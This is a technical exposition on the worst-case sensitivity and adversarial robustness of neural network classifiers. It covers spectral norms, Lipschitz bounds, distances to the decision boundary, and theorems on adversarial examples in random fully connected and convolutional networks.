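Worst-case sensitivity is the largest change in a network's output that any input change of a given size can cause. The Jacobian norm and the noise sensitivity S average over directions, but an attacker needs only one direction in which the network responds strongly. Whether that response changes the predicted class also depends on the logit gap.

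### The spectral norm and the Lipschitz constant

The spectral norm of the Jacobian J is the largest factor by which J can lengthen a small input change v:

$$\|J\|_2=\max_{v\neq 0}\frac{\|Jv\|}{\|v\|}$$

The earlier Jacobian, with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), multiplies a change in the first input by 3 and a change in the second by 1, so its spectral norm is 3. Its Frobenius norm, which determines the average response to noise, is √10, or about 3.16. A Jacobian with rows (√5, 0) and (0, √5) has the same Frobenius norm but multiplies a change in any direction by √5, or about 2.24. Noise therefore affects the two networks equally on average, but the worst perturbation changes the first network's output about a third more.

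The Jacobian describes the network at a single image. The Lipschitz constant covers a whole region. It is the smallest number L for which

$$\|f(u)-f(v)\|\le L\,\|u-v\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs u and v in the region. The constant is local if the region is a small neighbourhood and global if it contains all possible inputs. For example, the function max(x, 0) + 3 max(x − 1, 0) has slope 0 below x = 0, slope 1 between 0 and 1, and slope 4 above 1. Its local constant between 0 and 1 is 1, and its global constant is 4. As Scaman and Virmaux (2018) explain in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, the global constant equals the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches at any input.

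Like S, the Lipschitz constant depends on which output we measure. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove that the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of ½, correcting earlier papers that gave it as 1. The vector of class probabilities therefore never moves more than half as far as the vector of logits.

### Random directions and the worst direction

For a single output, such as one logit, the Jacobian has one row, the gradient g. A small perturbation δ of length r changes the output by g·δ. The change is largest, at r‖g‖, when δ points along g.

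To find the effect of a random perturbation of the same length, turn the coordinate axes so that g lies along the first one. The output now changes by ‖g‖ times the first coordinate of δ. The squares of the d coordinates add up to r², and in a random direction they all have the same average, so each averages r²/d. The typical change is therefore

$$\frac{r\,\|g\|}{\sqrt d}$$

The worst perturbation has √d times this effect, or about 55 times for a small colour image with 3,072 values. Under an l2 limit, this factor holds for every gradient, whatever the architecture, whereas under an l∞ limit it requires weights of equal size.

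A random perturbation of length r typically moves the output by r‖J‖_F/√d, and the worst one moves it by r‖J‖₂. With K outputs, J has K rows, so its Frobenius norm is between 1 and √K times its spectral norm. For ten classes, the worst perturbation therefore has between 17.5 and 55 times the effect of a typical random one.

At a given image, and to first order, the average response to noise therefore determines the worst-case response of the logits to within a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If a convolutional network's Frobenius norm is less than 1/√10 of a fully connected network's, its spectral norm must be lower too. If the convolutional network is still easier to fool, the cause must be a smaller logit gap or something that a first-order estimate misses. The argument applies less strictly to S, because S averages the logits before taking the variance and its noise isn't very small. A standard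 deviation of 0.1 on each of 3,072 values gives a perturbation with a length of about 5.5.

### The distance to another class

Suppose a network assigns an image x to one class, and let h_j be the amount by which that class's logit exceeds the logit of another class j. A small perturbation changes this lead to approximately

$$h_j(x+\delta)\approx h_j(x)+\nabla h_j(x)\cdot\delta$$

The lead shrinks fastest when δ points against its gradient, and each unit of length then reduces it by ‖∇h_j‖. Dividing the lead by this rate gives the distance at which class j draws level. The nearest class determines the distance D to a change of prediction:

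$$D=\min_j\frac{h_j(x)}{\|\nabla h_j(x)\|}$$

For the runner-up, h_j is the logit gap, but the runner-up is not always the nearest class. If "cat" leads "dog" by 2 and "ship" by 3, and the gradients of these leads have lengths 4 and 12, then "dog" is the runner-up but "ship" is nearer, at a distance of 3/12 = 0.25 compared with 2/4 = 0.5. For the two networks with linear logits in the earlier example, the formula gives 20/4 = 5 for A and 1/1 = 1 for B, which match the exact distances.

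The gradient of the lead can differ greatly from the gradients of the separate logits. If the Jacobian of two logits has rows (3, 0) and (3, 0), the gradient of the lead is zero and no small perturbation changes the class. If the rows are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the gradient of the lead has length 6. The spectral norm of the Jacobian is 3√2 (about 4.24) in both cases.

Multiplying all logits by ten makes every h_j and its gradient ten times larger. A lead of 2 with a gradient of length 4 becomes a lead of 20 with a gradient of length 40, and the distance stays at 0.5. The Lipschitz constant of the logits grows tenfold, but the same perturbations fool the network. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained a fully connected network with 256 hidden units on MNIST1D, a set of digit-like signals with 40 values each. The largest spectral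 norm at any training example grew 63-fold during training. They suggest that cross-entropy may cause such growth by pushing the weights towards infinity, but they saw similar behaviour with a squared-error loss. Without the logit gaps, we can't tell from this growth whether the network became easier to fool.

Testing a network with random noise reveals little about its resistance to attacks. To first order, with two classes, Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every input value changes the lead by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ‖∇h‖. It therefore reverses the prediction with probability Φ(−D/σ), where D is the distance to a wrong answer and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For D = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, this probability is Φ(−5), or about one in 3.5 million. The noise has a length of about 5.5, but a chosen perturbation of length just over 0.5 can change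 the class.

Under an l∞ limit, every input value can move by the full ε, so the gradient's l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, replaces its length in the formula. Suppose the lead is 2 and its gradient has length 4. If the gradient is spread evenly over 3,072 values, its l1 norm is about 222, and changing every value by 0.009 is enough to erase the lead. If the gradient is concentrated in one value, that value has to change by 0.5. The l2 distance is 0.5 in both cases, so one network can be more robust than another under one norm and less robust under the other.

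### When the first-order estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same up to the other class. In a ReLU network it is exact if no unit switches state within the distance D. Otherwise it can be too large or too small. Suppose the lead falls as 2 − 0.1t over a distance t, until a unit switches on at t = 1 and makes it fall by a further 5 per unit of distance. The estimate at the starting image is 20, but the class changes at about 1.4. If the lead is instead 1 − t up to t = 0.5 and constant afterwards, the estimate is 1, but the class never changes in that direction.

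The estimate is much worse when we compute it from probabilities, because the softmax saturates. Suppose there are two classes and the predicted class has a lead of 10, which falls by 1 per unit of distance, so the true distance is 10. The probability of the predicted class is 0.99995 and has to fall to 0.5, but its slope at the image is only 0.000045. Dividing the required fall by this slope gives a distance of about 11,000.

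A Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee where the gradient gives only an estimate. If the vector of logits moves by a length s, the difference between two of them changes by at most √2 s. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the logits that holds in a ball around the image. No perturbation within the ball can then change the class if it is shorter than

$$\frac{h}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

where h is the logit gap. The guarantee still holds if we replace L by any larger number, but the guaranteed distance shrinks. With a logit gap of 2, it is 0.35 for L = 4 and only 0.0014 for L = 1,000. The value of the guarantee therefore depends on how closely we can bound L from above.

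### The product bound and why it is loose

Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two layers, so no efficient general algorithm is likely to exist. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, write the Jacobian as a product

$$J(x)=W_\ell\,D_\ell(x)\,W_{\ell-1}\cdots D_1(x)\,W_0$$

The W matrices contain the weights, and each D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active ReLU unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Trying all on/off patterns would give an upper bound on the spectral norm, but a network with only 100 hidden units has 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰.

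The standard shortcut multiplies the spectral norms of the weight matrices. Since a ReLU never lengthens a change, the whole network can lengthen it by at most

$$\|W_\ell\|_2\,\|W_{\ell-1}\|_2\cdots\|W_0\|_2$$

This product bound is always valid, but several things can make it far too large.

Successive layers may amplify different directions the most. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 1, and the next multiplies them by 1 and 3. Together they amplify each input by at most 3, but the product bound is 9. Scaman and Virmaux analyse the case in which each layer strongly amplifies a single random direction. Each activation layer then reduces the attainable amplification by a factor of about π. With five weight layers and four activation layers between them, the product bound is about 100 times too large.

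Inactive units also loosen the bound. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). The product bound is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always zero and the true constant is 0. Biases have a similar effect, because they determine whether units reach their steepest slopes at the same inputs. A bound that ignores biases has to allow for the worst combination.

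The product bound can change while the function stays the same. For instance, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) has a product bound of √2. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weight by 1,000 leaves every output unchanged but raises the bound to about 1,000. Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent with an arbitrarily large product bound. So a lower product bound for one architecture is no evidence that the function it computes is less sensitive.

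### Tighter bounds, including those of 2025 and 2026

Some improvements only require combining the weights differently. For the l1 and l∞ norms, Pintore and Després replace every weight by its absolute value, multiply the matrices together and then take the norm of the product. For the two layers with factors (3, 1) and (1, 3), this gives a bound of 3 instead of 9. They prove that the result never exceeds the product bound in the same norm.

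LipSDP, a 2019 method that much later work builds on, uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU lies between 0 and 1. For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), adding the largest slopes of the two terms gives a bound of 5 on the Lipschitz constant. Neither ReLU decreases as x grows, so subtracting one from the other partly cancels their slopes, and the slope limits alone lower the bound to 3. The true constant is 1, because the expression equals ReLU(x). LipSDP applies the slope limits to all units at once by solving a semidefinite program, an optimization over matrices, which takes a great deal of computation for deep networks.

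More recent methods need less computation. ECLipsE replaces the large program with a sequence of small ones, one per layer. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as those of LipSDP, and another method, EP-LipSDP, preserves the optimal LipSDP bound by turning the program into an eigenvalue problem. Kuang and colleagues compared several bounds on a three-layer fully connected ReLU network, 100 units wide and trained on MNIST. The product bound was 26.78. Rescaling the units to minimize the product lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, and ECLipsE reached 17.88 in almost five minutes. More than half of the improvement therefore came from removing the arbitrary scale of the units.

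These bounds are global, whereas the guarantee for one image needs only a local bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes a bound for a ball around a chosen input. The method runs the centre of the ball through the network and calculates, layer by layer, how far the input to each unit can move within the ball. If a ReLU unit cannot switch state, its slope is fixed at 0 or 1, and the method can use that value instead of the whole range from 0 to 1. As the ball shrinks, the bound approaches the spectral norm of the Jacobian at the centre, which is about as tight as an upper bound can be for a small ball.

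Xu and Sivaranjani developed the method for fully connected networks. The same formulas apply in principle to a convolutional network once its filters are written as matrices, but these matrices are very large. The filters also have a structure that makes their spectral norm much easier to calculate.

### The spectral norm of a convolution

Take a one-dimensional signal with circular padding and the filter (1, −2, 1). If the input is a wave with frequency ω, measured in radians per pixel, its two neighbouring values always add up to 2 cos ω times the value between them. The filter therefore multiplies the wave by 2 cos ω − 2 and leaves its shape unchanged. In the language of linear algebra, waves diagonalize the convolution. Waves of different frequencies are perpendicular to one another as vectors, so no mixture of them can grow by more than the largest single gain, and this gain is the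 spectral norm. On a ring of eight pixels the gains are:

| Wavelength in pixels | Gain |
|---|---|
| constant signal | 0 |
| 8 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 8/3 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 4 |

The filter removes a constant signal and has its largest gain, 4, at the highest frequency, where the signal alternates between 1 and −1. Random noise contains all frequencies equally, so the filter amplifies it less. The noise variance in each output is 1² + (−2)² + 1² = 6 times the input variance, which gives a root-mean-square gain of √6, or about 2.45. The worst signal therefore has only 1.63 times the effect of typical noise.

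The short filter is what keeps the two gains close. With k weights a₁, …, a_k, the gain at any frequency is at most the sum of their absolute values, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}|a_j|\le\sqrt{k}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j^2}$$

The second square root is the root-mean-square gain, so the largest gain is at most √k times the root-mean-square gain, where √k is here √3, or about 1.73. The filter (1, 1, 1) reaches this limit at frequency zero, with a largest gain of 3 and a root-mean-square gain of √3. A layer of 3 × 3 filters on three colour channels has 27 weights per filter, so the same argument limits the factor to √27, or about 5.2, for images of any size.

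A dense matrix has no such limit. If all rows of a fully connected layer are the same, the layer responds to only one direction, and the factor is √d, or 55 for the colour image. A dense matrix with independent random weights behaves much more moderately. By a standard result of random matrix theory, a large matrix with m rows and d columns has a spectral norm of about √m + √d times the standard deviation of its weights. Its root-mean-square gain is √m times that standard deviation, which gives a factor of

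$$1+\sqrt{d/m}$$

A single random dense layer has a factor of 2 for a square matrix and about 6.5 for 100 units on the colour image, which is similar to the upper limit for the convolution. However, training can raise the factor to 55 for a dense layer but not for the convolution.

This limit applies to single layers, not to the whole network. A single logit still responds 55 times as strongly to the worst perturbation as to typical noise, however many convolutions come before it. Several convolutions in a row can also amplify the same wave. Applying (1, −2, 1) twice amplifies the alternating signal by 16, which equals the product of the two norms. By contrast, if we multiply two large random square matrices, each with a root-mean-square gain of 1, the product bound is 4, but the spectral norm is only about 2.6 because their worst directions do not line up. ReLU units between convolutions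 disturb the waves, so trained networks fall between these two cases, and we have to measure which frequencies they amplify most. The looseness of the product bound may therefore differ between architectures.

Scaman and Virmaux calculate the spectral norm of a convolutional layer without writing out its matrix. They start with a random image and repeatedly apply the convolution and then its transpose, rescaling the result each time. For the filter (1, −2, 1), each round multiplies the alternating signal by 16 and the wave with wavelength 4 by only 4, so the alternating signal soon dominates. The method also works with zero padding, where the waves are no longer exact solutions.

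### How far the bounds are from observed values

Scaman and Virmaux tested the product bound on two families of ReLU networks. The fully connected networks have 20 units per layer and fit a smooth random function of two inputs. With only two inputs, a search over a fine grid finds a value close to the true Lipschitz constant. The convolutional networks classify MNIST digits using convolutions in every layer, with 32 filters in the first layer and mostly 64 in the middle layers. For these, the researchers had to use simulated annealing, a random search that may miss the steepest points.

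| Layers | Fully connected: product bound | Fully connected: steepest slope found | Convolutional: product bound | Convolutional: steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 6.6 | 174 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 790 | 22.2 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 | 12,141 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 4.5 million | 107.8 |

For the fully connected networks, the product bound is 5 times too large with four layers and about 1,100 times too large with ten. The gap looks wider for the convolutional networks, but probably partly because simulated annealing can miss the steepest slopes. On the ten-layer fully connected network, it found a slope of 5.8, while the grid found 17.1. The table can't be used to compare architectures, because the fully connected networks fit a function of two numbers and the convolutional networks classify images.

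The researchers' own method, SeqLip, handles each pair of neighbouring layers together and lowered the bound for the ten-layer fully connected network to 2,463. For the much larger AlexNet, the product bound was 36 million and an approximate version of SeqLip gave 5.5 million. The approximation uses a local search and only the largest singular values of each layer, so its results are not guaranteed upper bounds.

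Khromov and Singh computed a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant by taking the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian at the training examples. To check this bound on a small problem, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units on 45 points in a plane, in three overlapping classes. The largest norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 on a grid of a million points, while the product bound was 389.1. The norm was largest near the boundaries between classes, close to training points.

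For ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the product bound exceeded the largest observed norm by about 40 orders of magnitude. A search for steeper places in a related network, ResNet18, used averages of pairs of the 1,000 images with the highest norms. The norms at these averages were less than twice as high. This suggests that the steepest slopes near real images are much closer to the observed norms than to the product bound, though there could be steeper places elsewhere.

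Comparing pairs of images gives a weaker lower bound than calculating Jacobians. The change in output between two images, divided by the distance between them, averages the slope over the whole path, so a short steep stretch has little effect. After 50,000 passes through the training data, one of Khromov and Singh's fully connected networks had a largest Jacobian norm of 19.4 at the training examples, while the steepest pair of examples gave 8.8.

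### What a comparison of architectures can establish

In *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks*, Bose (2022) used pairs of test images to compare a fully connected network with a convolutional one. For the fully connected network, the product bound was about 2,042, a tighter bound was 801, and the steepest pair gave 18.9. For the convolutional network, the product bound was 733 and the steepest pair gave 2.25. Bose concluded that a convolutional network has a much lower Lipschitz constant than a fully connected network of similar size.

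The data do not support such a general conclusion, because the task changed along with the architecture. The fully connected network classified MNIST digits and the convolutional one CIFAR-10 photographs. Bose reports an accuracy of 96.9% on MNIST and 54% on CIFAR-10, and a network that is undecided about many images may have smaller logits. The values also vary greatly within the paper. In two other runs, the steepest pairs gave 27.9 for the fully connected network and 19.3 for the convolutional one, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 8.4.

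Width can affect worst-case sensitivity as much as the choice of architecture does. Khromov and Singh trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the number of filters per layer. In one set of runs, the largest Jacobian norm at the training images was 148 with five filters in the first layer, 756 with ten and 106 with forty. In their experiments, the norm tends to peak when a network has about as many parameters as training images. Two architectures of equal size can lie on different sides of this peak, so comparing them at another size may give a different result.

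Upper bounds alone cannot rank two networks, even when the networks are compared on the same data and at a range of sizes. We can conclude that one network has the lower Lipschitz constant only if its upper bound is below a value observed for the other. In Bose's first comparison, the convolutional network's constant lies between 2.25 and 733 and the fully connected network's between 18.9 and 801, so either could be larger. A definite ranking would still not show which network is easier to fool, because neither range accounts for the logit gap. Dividing the gap by the length of its gradient at the same test images would give a first estimate of the distance to a wrong answer, which attacks could then check.

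## Sensitivity before any training

Before training, a network has random weights and has learned nothing about images, so any difference in sensitivity between a fully connected and a convolutional network must come from the architecture or the scale of the weights. Theorems and experiments on random networks show how large that difference is.

### A random linear classifier

The simplest case is a classifier with d independent normal weights of mean zero and variance 1/d, which assigns an image x to one of two classes by the sign of w·x. The weight vector w has a length of about 1. For a given image, w·x is a sum of d terms with variances x_i²/d, so its standard deviation is ‖x‖/√d. Each unit of distance along w changes the sum by about 1. The typical distance from the image to the boundary between the classes is therefore also

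$$\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt d}$$

For d = 3,072, this distance is 1.8% of the image's length. It also equals the root-mean-square pixel value. If that value is 0.5, the image has a length of 27.7 and the boundary is about 0.5 away.

The √d in this formula appears because a random weight vector is nearly perpendicular to any given image, which makes w·x small. The factor of √d between random and worst-case perturbations has a different cause, because it holds for every gradient. If w pointed in the same direction as x, the boundary would be a distance ‖x‖ away, but the worst perturbation would still have 55 times the effect of a random one. Training can turn the weights towards patterns in the images, so it can change the distance to the boundary but not the ratio between the effects of the two kinds of perturbation.

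### Gradients in deep networks

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) extended this reasoning to deep ReLU networks in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They assumed the common He initialization, which gives each weight mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit (its fan-in). They also assumed that half the ReLU units are inactive, independently of the weights.

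The derivative of a logit with respect to one input value is a sum over all paths from that input to the logit. Each path with only active units contributes the product of its weights. When we square the sum and average over the random weights, the cross-terms vanish because any two paths separate at some unit and use uncorrelated weights there. Only the squared contributions of single paths remain. A path through M hidden layers has M + 1 weights, each with a mean square of 2/n, and is active with probability 1/2^M. Its average squared contribution is therefore twice the product of the fractions 1/n along the path.

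That product is also the probability of following this path if we walk backwards from the logit and choose one of the n inputs at random at each unit. The probabilities of all paths add up to 1, so the squared length of the gradient is on average 2, whatever the width, depth or filter size. Weight sharing doesn't change this average, because a path passes through each layer only once and different layers have independent weights.

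The l2 norm of the gradient therefore does not depend on the size of the image, but the l1 norm, which determines the effect of an l∞ attack, grows with it. If all d derivatives have about the same size, each is about √(2/d), so the l1 norm is proportional to √d. A 256 × 256 image has 64 times as many values as a 32 × 32 image, so an l∞ attack with the same ε changes the logits about eight times as much. In a fully connected network, the derivatives are equally large on average. In a convolutional network, they differ slightly because pixels near the edge have fewer paths to the output, unless the network uses circular padding.

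Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state that vulnerability grows as √d under every norm, but this depends on how they limit the size of the input change. They let the l2 limit grow as √d so that the change per pixel stays the same. Under a fixed l2 limit, the first-order effect does not grow with d.

The theorem covers any sequence of convolutional and fully connected layers, with or without strides, but not pooling or residual connections, which add a layer's input to a later output. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that replacing strided layers with average pooling makes the gradients smaller. Averaging four values passes a quarter of the gradient back to each, which halves the gradient's length. If the four values are similar, as neighbouring values in a smooth image often are, their average is about as large as each value, so the logits shrink much less. By this rough estimate, each 2 × 2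 average pooling could move the boundary up to twice as far away.

### Distances in fully connected networks

A large gradient at the image does not prove that the boundary is near, because the slope may flatten before the boundary. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) rules this out for random fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. It proves that most images have an adversarial perturbation of length ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor, and that following the gradient finds it.

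For an image of length √d, the output is at most about √(ln d), while the gradient is longer than some constant. Moving the image by a multiple of √(ln d) switches off only a few of the clearly active units. The remaining units keep the gradient's length above a constant, so the output reaches zero within that distance.

Later proofs relaxed the condition on width but still required that the layers not be exponentially wide. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) removed this upper limit and proved that extremely wide networks are not more robust. Their result holds for a broad class of activation functions. They only needed to show that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, rather than everywhere around the image.

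### A lower limit and measured distances

These theorems show that the boundary is no farther away than about ‖x‖/√d. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2021) proves that, with high probability, it is not much nearer. The proof covers combinations of convolutional, fully connected, pooling and residual layers, in the limit of infinitely many channels per layer. In this limit, a random network's outputs at any set of images follow a joint normal distribution, and the proof bounds how quickly such outputs can change between images.

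The theorem is useful for estimating how the distance changes with d, but not how large it is. For d = 3,072 and no pooling, the formula guarantees an l2 distance of only about 0.007% of the image's length with probability one half, roughly 260 times less than the 1.8% above. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that the constant in their bound is not sharp.

The theorem also covers movement in a fixed direction chosen without knowledge of the weights. With a probability of at least one half, an image can move by 31% of its length in that direction before its class changes, regardless of how many pixels it has. Random networks are therefore sensitive to movement in only a few directions.

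Pooling weakens the guarantee. One factor in the guaranteed distance is the square root of a fraction, the number of positions before the final fully connected part over the number in the input. Two 2 × 2 poolings reduce 32 × 32 positions to 8 × 8, which divides the guarantee by four. This is compatible with the estimate that average pooling moves the boundary away, because the guarantee is only a lower limit, which can fall while the real distance grows.

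De Palma and colleagues also measured distances in four kinds of random network: fully connected with two hidden layers of 100 units, convolutional with four layers, convolutional with average pooling, and residual. For each input size, they attacked 200 networks at ten random images each with several attacks and kept the smallest successful perturbation. In all four, the median l2 distance stayed roughly constant as the images grew. The l1 distance grew as √d and the l∞ distance shrank as 1/√d, as the theory predicts for images with a fixed range of pixel values. These experiments support a common rate, but the distance could still be, say, twice as long in one architecture as in another.

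### Random convolutional networks

Unlike the lower limit, the theorems showing that nearby adversarial examples exist at first covered only fully connected networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended them to convolutional networks with an argument about rotations. Each position in an image has c channel values, which we can treat as a vector, and we can rotate all these vectors in the same way. Random filters have no preferred direction in this channel space, so the network is as likely to give any particular output for the rotated image as for the original.

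Suppose the activation function is odd, meaning that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. Reversing the sign of every value in the image then reverses the sign of the network's output. When the number of channels is even, reversing the image's signs is itself a rotation, so each class contains half of all the rotated copies. An isoperimetric inequality, which relates the size of a set to the size of its surroundings, implies that a set filling half of a high-dimensional space of rotations comes close to almost every point in that space. Almost every rotated copy is therefore close to one in the other class. The original is statistically no different from the copies, so it too is very likely close to an image in the other class.

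The resulting distance is at most about ‖x‖/√c, and it is shorter for typical inputs. This bound depends on the number of channels, c, and not on the number of input values. Daniely also proves a version for ReLU networks of fixed depth, in which the number of channels must grow faster than the logarithm of the input size. A photograph has only three colour channels, so the theorem gives no useful distance for ordinary images. It also does not show how to find the perturbation.

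A February 2026 proof closed most of the gap between the architectures. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) shows that a random convolutional network has an adversarial example at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, the same order as for fully connected networks. Here d is again the total number of input values. A single gradient step finds the example with at least 95% probability.

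The proof first shows that the output at the image is at most some constant a and that the gradient there has length at least C. It then shows that the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The slope within that distance is therefore at least 2C/3, so moving downhill by 2a/C lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign. This version describes many tiny steps, and the full proof extends it to one large step.

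Daniely and Mehalel control the gradient by bounding how much a random convolutional layer can amplify its input. They split the input into waves, as in the earlier calculation of a filter's spectral norm. With several channels, each frequency has its own small random matrix instead of a single gain. Standard results bound each matrix's spectral norm, and hence the whole layer's.

The theorem has several conditions:

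- The depth is constant, and the constants in the result depend on it.
- The number of channels does not increase too much from one layer to the next and never exceeds the number of positions.
- Every layer, including the input, has at least a multiple of log P channels, where P is the number of positions.
- The activation function is smooth, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it.

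Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result to hold for ReLU. The condition on the input channels is harder to reconcile with practice, because a photograph has three colour channels at any resolution. The architecture in the proof also has no pooling between the convolutions and the final fully connected layer.

### How the initial weights set S

According to these results, the two architectures have boundaries at about the same distance before training. Their noise sensitivity S can still differ greatly, because it depends on the scale of the logits. Forouzesh and colleagues derive S for a fully connected ReLU network whose initial weights follow a standard normal distribution.

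Let the input noise have variance σ² per value. Each unit in the first hidden layer adds up d noise values with random weights, so its noise has variance dσ². Half the units are inactive. A unit in the next layer therefore receives noise from about H/2 active units, which multiplies the variance by H/2. With M hidden layers of H units each, the noise in every logit has variance d(H/2)^M σ². Averaging K independent logits divides this by K:

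$$S=\frac{d}{K}\left(\frac{H}{2}\right)^{M}\sigma^2$$

Forouzesh and colleagues, for example, compare a four-layer network of 500 units per layer with a five-layer network of 165, and state that (H/2)^M is the same for both. This is nearly true for M = 4 and M = 5, which give 250⁴ ≈ 3.91 billion and 82.5⁵ ≈ 3.82 billion. But M is the number of hidden layers, and their layer counts include the output layer. Their three-layer network with 140 units per layer, for instance, has the stated 450,000 parameters only if two of its layers are hidden. So M should be 3 and 4, which give 15.6 million and 46.3 million. The five-layer network should therefore start with an S about three times as high as the four-layer network's, and it would need about 126 units per layer to match it.

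In the paper's plot, the two networks have the same S and test loss after training. Either training changed the ratio between their S values, or a factor of three is too small to see in the plot. By comparison, widening a four-layer network from 100 to 500 units multiplies the predicted S by 125.

With He initialization, the first layer multiplies the noise variance by d × 2/d = 2, and each later layer by H/2 × 2/H = 1. The result is

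$$S=\frac{2\sigma^2}{K}$$

which depends on neither width nor depth. The same calculation works for a convolutional layer if we use its fan-in, 27 for a 3 × 3 filter on three colours. The table applies both formulas to networks for CIFAR-10, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. It assumes that the convolutional network has 3 × 3 filters without padding.

| Network | Weights | S, standard normal | S, He |
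|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers of 500 | 2.04 million | 48 million | 0.002 |
| Fully connected, 4 hidden layers of 165 | 0.59 million | 142 million | 0.002 |
| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers of 140 | 0.45 million | 15,000 | 0.002 |
| Fully connected, 4 hidden layers of 130 | 0.45 million | 55 million | 0.002 |
| Convolutional, 5 filters, then 100 units | 0.45 million | 3,000 | 0.002 |

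Forouzesh and colleagues compare the two architectures using the equal-sized networks in the third and fifth rows. Both networks started from standard normal weights. Before training, the formula gives the convolutional network an S about one-fifth that of the fully connected network, because the product of its fan-ins (27, 4,500 and 100) is smaller than that of the fully connected network's (3,072, 140 and 140). He initialization removes this difference. A comparison of trained networks that started from standard normal weights may therefore partly reflect the initialization.

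To first order, all five networks in the table have the same typical distance to the boundary, even though their values of S range from 0.002 to 142 million. In a random ReLU network without biases or pooling, the mean square of a logit is the mean-square pixel value times the squared length of the logit's gradient, whatever the scale of the weights. The typical logit divided by the length of its gradient is therefore the root-mean-square pixel value, ‖x‖/√d, as it is for the linear classifier. For two classes, the difference between the logits has the same ratio to the length of its own gradient, and this ratio is the first-order distance to the boundary.

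### Depth and prediction before training

The effect of depth on sensitivity depends on the initialization and on what stays fixed as layers are added. Forouzesh and colleagues conclude from their formula that a deep, narrow network is less sensitive than a shallow, wide one. This is correct if H^M stays fixed, since each additional layer then halves S. If the number of weights stays fixed instead, the deeper network is more sensitive. Of the two fully connected networks with 0.45 million weights in the table, the one with four hidden layers has an S about 3,600 times as high as the one with two. With He initialization, depth makes no difference.

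Forouzesh and colleagues also found that S before training predicts the test loss after training. All the networks in this test started from standard normal weights and used no dropout, batch normalization or max-pooling. They explain that both conditions are necessary because regularization affects training without changing S beforehand, and because He and Xavier initialization, which both scale weights by the number of connections, make S independent of the number of hidden units.

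The second condition greatly limits the claim. With He initialization, every plain network has the same S before training, so S cannot help choose between them. With standard normal weights, S indicates how large the initial logits are. In the network with three hidden layers of 500 units, these logits are typically around 100,000. At that scale, the training loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. Training stops soon afterwards, so the logits probably remain very large. Their size could explain the prediction, as it could explain the correlation between test loss and S after training.

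Forouzesh and colleagues also compared initialization methods and found that normally distributed He weights gave the lowest S after training and the lowest test loss. For the network in the first row of the table, changing from standard normal to He weights lowers S before training by a factor of 24 billion. Some of the improvement in test loss could again come from smaller logits.

### From random to trained weights

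For random weights, theory gives no reason to expect convolution by itself to make the distance to the decision boundary much shorter or longer. The distance has the same order, ‖x‖/√d, in both kinds of network, but constant factors could differ, especially because of pooling, which is mostly not covered by the theorems that prove nearby adversarial examples exist. One network could be two or three times as robust as another without contradicting any of these theorems, and that difference could determine whether an attack of a given size succeeds.

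Training can change the distance by a similar factor. De Palma and colleagues trained their residual network to separate odd from even digits in MNIST and two groups of classes in CIFAR-10. The median distance stayed about the same as in random networks for MNIST images but fell by a factor of about three for CIFAR-10 images. The researchers suggest that the CIFAR-10 networks relied on noise-like signals, since these networks classified 98.8% of the training images correctly but only 82.5% of the test images. The architecture was the same apart from the number of input channels, so the difference must come mainly from the data.

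Some properties of random networks survive training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to 256 × 256 by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. The l1 norm of the loss gradient still grew as √d, although accuracy stayed the same. During training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, which might mean that networks behave more like random ones away from their training data. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, where the images had length √d = 28, Daniely and Schacham found adversarial examples a few units away from most images.

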